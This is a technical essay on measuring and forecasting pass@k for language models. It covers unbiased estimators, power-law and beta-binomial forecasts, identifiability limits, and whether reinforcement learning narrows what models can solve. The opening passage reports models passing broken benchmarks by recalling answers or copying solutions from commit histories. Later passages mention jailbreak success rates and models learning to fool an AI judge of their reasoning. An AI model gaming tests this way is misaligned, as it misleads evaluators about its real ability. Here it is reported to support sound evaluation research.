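Models may pass faulty tests by remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that were almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its chain of thought. Models can also look the answer up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models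 copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. More attempts give a model more chances to produce the required name, so pass@k can keep rising on a faulty task even if the underlying fix doesn't improve.

### What to hold fixed and report

An evaluator comparing two models should use the same problems, grader and answer-extraction rule for both. She should also set a length limit that few answers reach, and report how many answers from each model reached it. Yang's results show that an equal limit can still favour the model with shorter answers.

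Published scores often don't meet this standard. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 open reasoning models whose developers tested them at temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Top-p, which restricts each draw to the most probable tokens, also differed. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran their own tests, changing top-p moved pass@1 by up to 8 points, as did running one model on different hardware. Some of both effects is probably noise.

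The software that runs the model also affects the score. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolates this effect by fixing the GPU, numerical precision and prompt format, setting the temperature to 0 and sending one request at a time. Most evaluators won't control all of these, but they can at least report the software and its version.

I would report both models' scores at one shared temperature, and again with each model at its own best temperature, chosen on problems not used for the score. If the order of the models changes, the ranking depends on temperature. Someone should also check the grader by reading a sample of accepted answers from each model, especially on problems solved only once or twice, and a sample of rejected answers on problems that no model solved.

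## Estimating pass@k for more attempts than were sampled

Evaluators often want pass@k for more attempts than they can practically make. On 500 problems, drawing 16 samples each takes 8,000 attempts, but estimating pass@1,000 with the unbiased formula takes at least 500,000. No formula can avoid this limit without further assumptions. When k exceeds n, the number of samples per problem, an evaluator has to assume something about how difficulty varies across the problems, and the forecast depends on that assumption.

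### Why no unbiased estimator exists

Suppose an evaluator draws one sample, which passes with probability p, and wants to estimate pass@2. Any rule she uses reports some number a if the sample fails and some number b if it passes. The rule's average estimate is a(1 − p) + bp, a straight line in p, while the true pass@2 is the curve 2p − p². A line meets this curve at two points at most, so every rule is biased for all but at most two values of p.

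The same argument works for any n. A rule assigns a number T(c) to each possible count of correct answers, and its average is

Σ_{c=0}^{n} T(c) · C(n, c) p^c (1−p)^(n−c).

Each term multiplies n factors of p or 1 − p, so the sum is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. Pass@k, 1 − (1−p)^k, has degree k. Two polynomials that agree for every p between 0 and 1 must have the same degree, so no choice of T works when k is larger than n. Using the order of the results or adding randomness doesn't help, because the average is still a polynomial of degree at most n. *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on measuring calibration errors, gives a short proof and credits the result to Halmos (1946). *Proper losses for discrete generative models* (2022) states the same result for binomial counts.

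Biased estimates are still possible, but the obvious one, the plug-in estimator, is useless. With 16 samples, it gives a problem with even one success a pass@1,000 of 1 − (15/16)^1,000, which is practically 1, and it gives a problem with no successes 0. The plug-in pass@1,000 is therefore practically the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, that share averages about 67%, while the measured pass@1,000 is about 93%.

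### Power laws

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 samples per problem from several open models on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Some of the gains were enormous. Pythia-160M, a very small model, rose from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. They found that a formula with two fitted constants, a and b, described many of the curves:

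pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b).

Both constants are negative when the curve rises towards 100%. To fit them, Brown and colleagues took up to 40 points from each measured curve, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale up to k = 10,000. This tests how well the formula describes a known curve, an easier task than forecasting an unknown one.

The formula can also forecast pass@k at larger k. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, pass@16 is 66.9% and pass@100 is 82.9%. A curve of this form through those two points predicts 93.1% at k = 1,000 and 97.3% at k = 10,000, close to the measured values of 93.3% and 98.4%. However, this is one model on one benchmark, and an evaluator with only 100 samples per problem would have noisier estimates of pass@16 and pass@100 to start from.

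Brown and colleagues note that the formula doesn't closely fit Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs. When a and b are negative, the formula also implies that a model will solve every problem if given enough attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 problems. The answer key for that one was wrong, giving an average loss of $3 on some horse races instead of $3.50. More attempts at it would mostly produce the correct answer and be marked wrong.

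### Many very hard problems

A power law is surprising for these curves because the failure rate on any single problem, (1−p)^k, falls exponentially, with each extra attempt removing the same fraction of the remaining failures. A power law falls much more slowly, in proportion to k^(−b) for some positive b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how averaging exponential curves across problems can produce a power law.

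Suppose the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then exactly 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law with b = 1 for large k. After 100 attempts it is about 1%, and 95% of the remaining failures come from problems with p below 0.03, because the model has solved nearly all the others. As k grows, the remaining failures come from ever harder problems, so how fast the average falls depends on the number of very hard problems.

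Schaeffer and colleagues proved this in general. If the density of problems with success rate p is close to C·p^(b−1) when p is near zero, then for large k

1 − pass@k ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in k implies this pile-up near zero. With b = 0.5, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts.

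Their theory also explains an exception. In data on jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules), the failure rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. The attacks had succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggested fitting the distribution of p first and calculating the curve from it. On synthetic data, this recovered the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. But the distribution's shape near zero is the hardest part to observe. A model with p = 0.01 on a problem fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time, and one with p = 0.001 does so 98% of the time, so the two look almost alike.

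### The beta-binomial forecast

A beta distribution is a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used one to describe how failure rates vary between problems. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a forecasting method. They assume that the success rates follow

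f(p) = p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, which makes the total probability 1. A smaller α means more very hard problems. If problem i has n_i samples, the probability of exactly c_i successes is

C(n_i, c_i) · B(c_i + α, n_i − c_i + β) / B(α, β).

Multiplying these probabilities over all the problems gives the likelihood, and the method chooses the α and β that make it largest. The forecast is the average of 1 − (1−p)^k under the fitted distribution:

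pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

If the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, for example, pass@1 is 25%, pass@8 is 63%, pass@100 is 89% and pass@1,000 is 96%. The formula can be evaluated for k greater than n.

Kazdan and colleagues prefer this to log-log regression, which fits a straight line to estimates of pass@k on logarithmic scales. Ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but the noise varies with k, and the estimates for different k all come from the same samples. On a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate for one k determines the estimates for all the others.

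They also object that some datasets may not follow a power law at all, and that others follow one only at large k. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.8/k + 0.04/k^0.25. The first term dominates at small k, and the failure rate falls from 84% at k = 1 to 7% at k = 16. Extending a straight line through those two points on logarithmic scales gives a failure rate of 0.02% at k = 10,000. The true rate is 0.41%, nearly 19 times higher, because the second term shrinks more slowly and by then makes up almost all of the failure rate.

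### Sampling the hard problems more

For large k, it hardly matters whether the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 0.25 or 0.75, because it will almost certainly solve the problem within k attempts either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and break ties by choosing the one with the fewest attempts. A problem that the model solves on the first attempt gets no more attempts until every other problem has a success too.

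A calculation supports this. An evaluator who already knew each p would minimise the variance of a plug-in estimate by giving each problem samples in proportion to √(p(1−p)^(2k−1)). This quantity is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for k = 1,000. The ideal allocation gives no samples to problems with p = 0, whereas the practical rule can give them most of its samples. Those samples are still useful, because only many failures can distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one.

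Stopping at the first success biases the observed success rate c/n, but the likelihood remains valid. The choice of the next problem depends only on results already in the data, so it doesn't change which α and β fit best. Stopping at the first success does rule out log-log regression, which needs the same n for every problem.

In one synthetic test, Kazdan and colleagues drew 64 success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and forecast pass@1,000 from 256 attempts in total. The typical error was about 0.4 percentage points with equal sampling and 0.2 with the adaptive rule. This pass@1,000 was easy to forecast because an even spread is itself a beta distribution and the true value averages 99.9%. Always forecasting 100% would have given a typical error of 0.3 points or less.

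### The test against 10,000 samples

Kazdan and colleagues also tested the full method on real results, including those released by Brown's group. The data contain 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from programming, mathematics and jailbreaking sets, with three to six models per set. Kazdan's group gave each forecasting method a small part of the data and compared its predictions for k from 10 to 1,000 with pass@k computed from all 10,000 attempts at each problem. In the main comparison, each method was given 10,000 attempts across all problems, or about 78 per problem on a set of 128.

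The beta-binomial forecasts were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. An extended version of Schaeffer's method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Log-log regression was the least accurate and often predicted pass rates above 100%.

Two problems make the comparison less decisive. The regression, as Kazdan and colleagues write it, fits a power law to pass@k itself, and that curve must eventually exceed 100%. Brown's formula can't exceed 100% when a is negative, so the result is only weak evidence against it. The new method was also the only one to use adaptive sampling, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of the beta-binomial fit from the benefit of better-chosen samples. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't easily isolate the effect of the sampling rule on these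 datasets.

They also acknowledge that the forecast may not converge to the true pass@k even with unlimited samples, because the real difficulty distribution may not be a beta distribution. For instance, a beta distribution gives no weight to a p of exactly zero, so it always predicts that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. They tried a version that adds a group of impossible problems, but the data can't be used to check success rates much below 1 in 10,000.

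### Same counts, different futures

Assumptions are needed however many problems are used, because n samples per problem determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n (the first n moments). Pass@k for k above n also depends on higher moments. Pranav Singh and Prashant Singh worked out how much this leaves undetermined in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (September 2026).

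Singh and Singh show how to build, for any n, two benchmarks that produce the same counts of correct answers but differ in pass@k beyond n. One benchmark has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other has only a few distinct rates, chosen by a method for approximating integrals (Gauss–Legendre quadrature) so that the first n moments match. For n = 3, two rates are enough, with half the problems at p = 0.211 and half at p = 0.789. On both benchmarks, the model solves a quarter of the problems 0 times in three attempts, a quarter once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times. Their failure rates then separate:

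| Benchmark | k = 3 | k = 8 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates spread evenly | 25% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Two rates only | 25% | 7.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The failure rate follows a power law on one benchmark and falls exponentially on the other. With three samples per problem, it would be impossible to tell the two apart however many problems they contained, but a fourth sample per problem would start to reveal the difference. Singh and Singh show the same effect at n = 64. They also construct pairs of benchmarks with identical counts but different power-law exponents, so the exponent that Schaeffer's group estimates depends partly on the distribution they fit.

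Pass@k can sometimes be determined even when k is larger than the number of samples per problem. Suppose we sample a model twice on each of an unlimited supply of problems, and the two answers are always both right or both wrong. Each problem's success probability p must then be 0 or 1, so pass@k is known for every k.

Statisticians knew the general limit before language models. F. M. Lord studied the problem in the 1960s for psychological tests, where many people each answer a few questions, according to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019). Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) proved in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that with n flips per coin, any method for recovering the distribution of the coins' biases has a worst-case average error above 1/(4n), however many coins there are. The error is the average distance the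 estimated biases would have to move to match the true ones. For n = 16 the bound is 1/64. A shift that small barely affects pass@1, but moving a problem from p = 0 to p = 1/64 changes its pass@1,000 from 0 to almost 100%.

### How wide the range is on real data

Singh and Singh also measured how much the missing moments matter in practice. They took four sets of results from Brown's data and treated each problem's success rate over 10,000 attempts as its true p. From these they calculated the counts that an evaluator would see with 16 or 64 samples per problem and an unlimited supply of similar problems. They then found the lowest and highest failure rates at k = 1,000 that any distribution with those counts could have:

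| Benchmark and Llama 3 model | Measured failure rate at k = 1,000 | Possible range, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 samples, the highest possible failure rate is 1.5 times the lowest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and over 2,600 times the lowest for the 70B model on MATH. In percentage points, however, the CodeContests range is wider, at 27 points compared with under 8 for the 70B model on MATH. With 64 samples, all four ranges narrow to almost nothing.

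Estimating pass@k for k > n is difficult mostly because of problems with p between about 1/k and 1/n, which are hard enough to go unsolved in n attempts but likely to be solved in k. The number of these problems doesn't predict the width of the range, though. In a synthetic test, Singh and Singh kept the hard problems fixed and changed only the success rates of the easy ones. At n = 64, the relative width of the range varied by a factor of more than 10^16.

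These ranges leave out the noise from having a limited number of problems. Singh and Singh give a simple interval that includes it. If [a, b] is a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at n, the failure rate at k lies between a^(k/n) and b with at least the same confidence. The upper limit holds because extra attempts can't raise the failure rate, and the lower limit follows from Jensen's inequality. For the 8B model on 128 MATH problems with 16 samples each, the interval typically runs from almost 0 to 42%, which is too wide to be of much use.

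### What a forecast is worth

Singh and Singh fitted the beta-binomial model to the same four cases, using the exact counts for n = 64. For this comparison, they set p to 0.00005 instead of 0 for problems with no success in 10,000 attempts. That choice matters on CodeContests, where 87 of the 140 problems had no success.

| Benchmark and Llama 3 model | Reference pass@1,000 | Beta-binomial forecast |
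|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| MATH, 70B | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 99.79% | 99.999% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 31.9% | 27.7% |

On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate was 0.001%. The 95% interval for the true rate starts at 0.09%, more than 85 times higher. Almost all the remaining failures came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. It solved each of the other 126 problems more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to a benchmark like that gives almost no weight to one extreme outlier.

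Whether this failure is serious depends on what the forecast is for. The GSM8K forecast has the smallest error of the four, 0.2 percentage points, which would barely affect the squared-error measure that Kazdan and colleagues used. But the forecast is badly wrong for someone who needs to know how often 1,000 attempts will all fail. The test also covers only part of Kazdan and colleagues' method, because it sampled all problems equally. The adaptive rule would have given most of the attempts to that one hard problem, and Singh and Singh didn't test whether this would improve the forecast.

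A parametric forecast can be accurate despite the impossibility result, but a good fit to the observed counts can't justify it, because other distributions fit equally well and give different forecasts. The evidence has to come from how well the method has predicted results on samples it didn't use. The beta-binomial method has a fairly good record up to k = 1,000, but much of that record comes from the same few benchmarks and from models released in 2024 or earlier. An evaluator can also check the method herself by forecasting pass@64 from 16 samples per problem and comparing the forecast with the estimate from 64 samples per problem. A bad forecast at 64 is a clear warning, but a good one is weaker evidence about k = 1,000, because a problem with p = 0.001 hardly affects pass@64.

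Sometimes she can avoid forecasting. To measure pass@1,000, she can stop working on a problem at its first success, because later attempts can't change whether the model solved it within 1,000. On the GSM8K set, this would take fewer than 1,200 attempts in total on average, compared with 2,032 for 16 samples per problem. This gives an unbiased estimate of pass@1,000, though she can't use the stopped counts to calculate pass@1 in the usual way. Stopping early reduces the number of attempts less on a set like CodeContests, where most problems would use all 1,000.

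For k up to n, Singh and Singh recommend estimating pass@k directly and recording the whole evaluation procedure. For k above n, they ask evaluators to state exactly what they are estimating and how they sampled, and to give either the range of values compatible with the counts or a confidence region. Any forecast from a parametric model should appear separately, labelled as conditional on that model, with its accuracy on held-out samples.

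Their theorem assumes that attempts are independent, that every problem gets the same n, and that the problems are sampled from a larger population. Correlated attempts or adaptive sampling need a separate analysis. If the list of problems is fixed, each problem has its own p, which the evaluator can estimate as precisely as she likes by drawing more samples for that problem. But with n samples per problem, she still has no unbiased estimate of pass@k for k greater than n.

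## Whether a high pass@k shows unused capability

A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts may seem to have an ability it usually fails to use. Yue and colleagues treated pass@k at large k as the boundary of what a model can solve, and also as a target for training. They subtracted the model's pass@1 after reinforcement learning from the pass@256 of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). On olympiad-style problems the difference was more than 40 percentage points, and they concluded that current training methods leave much of the base model's potential unused.

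That conclusion assumes that training could turn rare successes into reliable ones, which looks doubtful in extreme cases. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that Brown's group tested, reached 57% on MATH with 10,000 attempts per problem, but no training is likely to bring a model that small close to 57% on its first attempt.

### What "capable" means

The Codex paper has a stricter standard. In an appendix on alignment, Chen and colleagues wanted to distinguish a model that can't write good code from one that can but doesn't. They call a model capable of a task if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform it. Sufficient evidence is that the model does something else that requires the task, or that it can be made to do the task by prompting, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, or by some other method that draws on its existing abilities. Codex, for example, wrote worse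 code after a prompt with subtly buggy examples than after one with correct examples, so it was capable of better code than it wrote after the buggy ones.

One lucky sample doesn't meet this standard. Drawing 1,000 samples and keeping the one that passes the tests is arguably a way of using existing abilities, but it relies partly on the tests to select that sample.

When people say that a model "can" solve a problem, they may mean that it has a non-zero probability of giving a correct answer, that it would give one within a realistic number of samples, or that training or prompting could make it solve the problem reliably.

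A non-zero probability of producing a correct solution shows very little about a model's capability. At any temperature above 0, the sampling formula gives every token some chance, so every text within the length limit is possible unless a setting such as top-p drops the least likely tokens. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution.

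Pass@k measures whether repeated sampling works at a realistic cost if k attempts are affordable and there is a way to identify the correct answer. A model with a probability p = 0.001 of solving a problem on each attempt needs 693 attempts for an even chance of solving it. At $2.96 each, the price of a medium-effort GPT-6 Astra attempt on the audit benchmark, that would cost about $2,050 per problem.

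The closest match to what Chen and colleagues mean by capability is whether training could make the model reliable. Pass@k can provide some evidence of this, but testing it requires training or prompting the model and measuring pass@1 again.

### Base models overtake trained ones

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answers, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of answers to each problem, raises the probability of those that scored above the group's average, and lowers the probability of the rest.

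Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. They compared base and trained versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B on six mathematics benchmarks, from grade-school word problems to the 2024 AIME. They also tested two pairs of models on programming and one pair on mathematics problems with images. They sampled from all the models at temperature 0.6, and the largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others.

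The trained models led at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern. The trained models had become more reliable on many problems, but the number of problems they never solved had also grown.

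Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k, so the right-hand end of each curve counts solved problems, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many problems only one of the two models solved. Minerva has 272 problems, so a 9-point gap is about 24 of them. Even if the base model solved 49 problems that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved 25 that the base model missed, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

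The 2024 AIME results are much weaker evidence. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If the models were equally good, the four problems that only one of them solved would all favour the same model one time in eight. On the 50 or so programming problems for which Yue and colleagues list individual results, the base model solved four that the trained model missed, and the trained model solved one that the base model missed.

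The best evidence comes from a longer training run. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and held back 821 others for testing:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-back problems | pass@256, held-back problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
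| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Pass@256 on the held-out problems fell by 5.2 points over the run, or about 43 problems, which is too many to be due to chance.

The decline did not appear in every comparison. The same researchers compared six training algorithms, using the 150-step version of GRPO. On the held-back problems, three of the six trained models scored slightly above the base model at k = 256 and three scored below it. On the 500 problems of MATH500, all six solved between one and six more problems than the base model. A moderate amount of training can therefore more than double pass@1 while hardly changing pass@256.

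### Were the rare successes real solutions?

To check for lucky guesses on mathematics problems, Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought, the reasoning that the models wrote before their answers, for problems solved less than 5% of the time:

| Problems | Base model: solved, with at least one sound solution | Trained model: solved, with at least one sound solution |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25, 24 | 25, 23 |
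| 2024 AIME, after filtering | 7, 5 | 6, 4 |
| Visual mathematics | 8, 7 | 8, 7 |

(They left one of the base model's seven AIME problems out of the count because its solution skipped steps and they couldn't judge it.)

This check shows that many rare successes are real. It is weaker evidence of the size of the base model's lead on the AIME, because it covers only the 18 problems that remained after filtering out those with guessable answers. The base model still overtook the trained model on these problems, but they are too few to support a strong conclusion.

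They also asked whether the base model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions. They measured this with perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log P(token t | the problem and the earlier tokens)).

A response has low perplexity under a model when the model assigns fairly high probability to its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that training had introduced no new reasoning.

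Two problems are too few to support that conclusion, and perplexity is a poor guide to p in any case. It averages over tokens, so a solution can have an ordinary perplexity even if it contains a step that the base model almost never takes. If one key token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other 999 are perfectly predictable, the perplexity is only 1.01.

### Would pass@8 have revealed the crossing?

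The base model's pass@k usually overtook the trained model's only at k above 8. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model's probability p of solving a problem in one sample is 0.3 on 60% of a benchmark's problems, 0.02 on 20%, and zero on the rest. Training raises the 0.3 to 0.8 but lowers the 0.02 to zero on half of those problems.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
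| Base model | 18.4% | 59.5% | 74.5% | 79.9% |
| Trained model | 48.2% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 69.9% |

At k = 8 the trained model is still 2 points ahead, and the curves cross between k = 9 and k = 10. An evaluator with only eight samples per problem would see the lead shrink from 30 points to 2, which suggests that the base model might overtake at larger k. She couldn't tell whether it would, because a lead also shrinks when both models approach the same limit.

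The trained model is better for a user who can make eight attempts. Its lower pass@256 matters to someone who can check hundreds of answers, or who plans further training that depends on rare successes.

### When the reasoning must also be correct

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that lucky guesses inflate the base model's score at large k. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the usual unbiased formula but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

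Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues had tested the same trained model and found that its base model overtook it on the 2024 AIME as k grew. Wen and colleagues reproduced this kind of crossing with ordinary pass@k, but with CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which the base model can't have seen during training.

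The other benchmarks gave less support. On MATH500 and AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the base model could solve nearly everything with enough attempts, and the difference was small. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found their 9-point gap, the trained model showed no improvement even under the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva has many physics problems and free-form answers, while the training problems were mathematical and had whole-number answers.

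For programming, where lucky guesses are rare, they used ordinary pass@k. AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, with k up to 1,024. Skywork-OR1, another trained model, also kept its lead on the newest version. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite for two other trained models on programming. RLVR therefore doesn't always lower pass@k at large k, and the outcome seems to depend on the training recipe, the starting model and the problems.

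### Can a model judge the reasoning?

The AIME result depends on another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which judged the chains of thought. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each chain and reported results under three rules, which accepted the reasoning if any verdict was favourable, if most were, or only if all were. The trained model led under all three rules.

Changing the rule doesn't remove errors that the judge makes consistently, and these can affect the two models differently. Suppose the base model finds two sound solutions to a problem in 1,024 attempts, the trained model finds 50, and the judge wrongly rejects 30% of sound solutions at random. The judge will reject both of the base model's solutions 9% of the time, making the problem look unsolved, but will almost never reject all 50 of the trained model's. Wrongly accepting flawed solutions helps whichever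 model guesses more. If a model reaches the right answer 20 times by luck and the judge accepts 5% of flawed solutions, the problem has a 64% chance of counting as solved.

Wen and colleagues checked for wrongful rejections by reading cases where the base model had a few correct answers but no accepted reasoning. They agreed with the judge that those solutions contained serious errors, so wrongful rejections are unlikely to explain the whole gap. This check can't detect flawed solutions that the judge accepted.

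Training may also teach a model to write reasoning in which this judge finds no mistakes, even when there are some. Wen and colleagues mention this interpretation and list the reliance on a model as judge as a key limitation. Their training data show that a model can give correct answers with incorrect reasoning. For the median question among those the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time in training, the judge found errors in the chains of thought of about 30% of the correct answers.

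The disagreement with Yue and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Both groups found that base models catch up with trained ones under ordinary pass@k and that only some rare successes are sound. Guessing probably explains a good part of the base model's gains at large k on the AIME. But it can't explain the fall in pass@256 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, in the Flat-RLVR experiments described below.

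### Agents that can search

Those tests gave the model no tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested agents that can look things up in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each allows at most T rounds of interaction. Separating T from k is useful because some tasks take more than one step. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must identify the director before it can search for that person. Extra attempts limited to one search each don't replace the second search.

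They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching, then drew 64 attempts per test question. On 100 questions where the second search depends on the first, the original model scored slightly higher at k = 1 (36.3% against 33.5%). The curves crossed near k = 4, and by k = 64 the trained model had solved 81 questions and the original 77. This reverses the pattern Yue and colleagues found, and pass@8 would have been enough to show it here.

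The 4-point lead comes from five questions gained and one lost. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 22% of the time. A second set of 100 questions, which needed two independent searches, also had five gains and one loss. Together, the two sets have ten gains and two losses. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is moderate evidence that training helped at k = 64.

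Failing 64 times doesn't show that the original model couldn't have solved the new questions with any number of attempts, because a success rate of up to 4.6% is still plausible. Zhai and colleagues explain the gain by their finding that training mostly shifted probability among strategies the original model already used. If so, the original model would presumably have solved some of those questions eventually.

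The drop at k = 1 is also odd, because GRPO rewards single attempts. With 6,400 attempts per model, the difference of 2.8 points is larger than sampling noise would explain. Because this training run lowered the score it was supposed to raise, it is weak evidence about what successful training does.

Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations of the same 200 problems gave a clearer result. On the questions with dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse happened only once. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The fine-tuned model also tried a median of 10 different search sequences per question, compared with 44 for the original model.

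### Adding a few solutions from a teacher

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. The algorithm gives answer i the weight

(r_i − mean(r)) / (sd(r) + ε),

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, sd is the standard deviation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every r_i is 0, every weight is 0.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this with a stronger teacher model. They drew up to 256 samples per training problem to find the ones the model being trained rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned that model on the teacher's solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, then ran GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. They did this three times for each of five models.

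Averaged over the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and MATH500, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5 points. The average weights the three benchmarks equally, so one AIME problem counts almost 17 times as much as one MATH500 problem. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average gain of 8 points comes from 11 problems out of 560.

The AIME scores in the paper are all multiples of 1/30, or of 1/90 where Cai and colleagues averaged three runs. This is expected at k = n = 256, where each problem is either solved or not, but at k = 1 it is a sign that they didn't use the unbiased formula on all 256 samples. That formula would give a problem with three correct answers a score of 3/256, and the average over 30 problems would rarely be a multiple of 1/30. They probably counted a problem as solved at k if any of its first k samples was correct. This method is unbiased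 but noisy, and each pass@1 score depends on a single attempt per problem. The pass@256 scores would be the same either way.

Other discrepancies in the paper are harder to explain. The trained Qwen2.5-7B has a pass@1 of 63.9% on MATH500 in the main results but 46.1% in an appendix. The paper also counts 86 problems as unsolved by the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but that model's pass@256 scores imply 53.

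The starting scores are also suspiciously low for two of the models. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored between 0% and 3.3% at pass@1 on the AIME, even though Wen and colleagues trusted the latter to judge AIME solutions. At k = 256, Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of the 2025 exam, while Wu's group got 60% from the smaller Qwen3-4B with 1,024 samples. A short length limit or a problem with extracting answers could explain the low scores. Training might then have taught the models to finish within the limit or to format their answers, in which case the base models' pass@256 understated what they could already do.

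If the gains are real, they come from reinforcement learning and a teacher together. The experiments don't include a model that received only the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the written reasoning of a teacher, the much larger DeepSeek-R1, stayed well above its base model at every k they tested. A base model's pass@k at large k is therefore not an upper limit on what further training can achieve, though DeepSeek-R1 may have added abilities instead of bringing out existing ones.

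### Problems gained and forgotten

A change in pass@256 is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, so a small change can result from large gains and losses. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) reports the two separately. At every tenth training step, its method moves the model's parameters a short distance in the direction that worsens the training objective fastest, computes the update there, and applies it from the original position. This favours solutions that still work when the parameters change slightly, and is meant to stop training from concentrating on a few ways of solving each problem.

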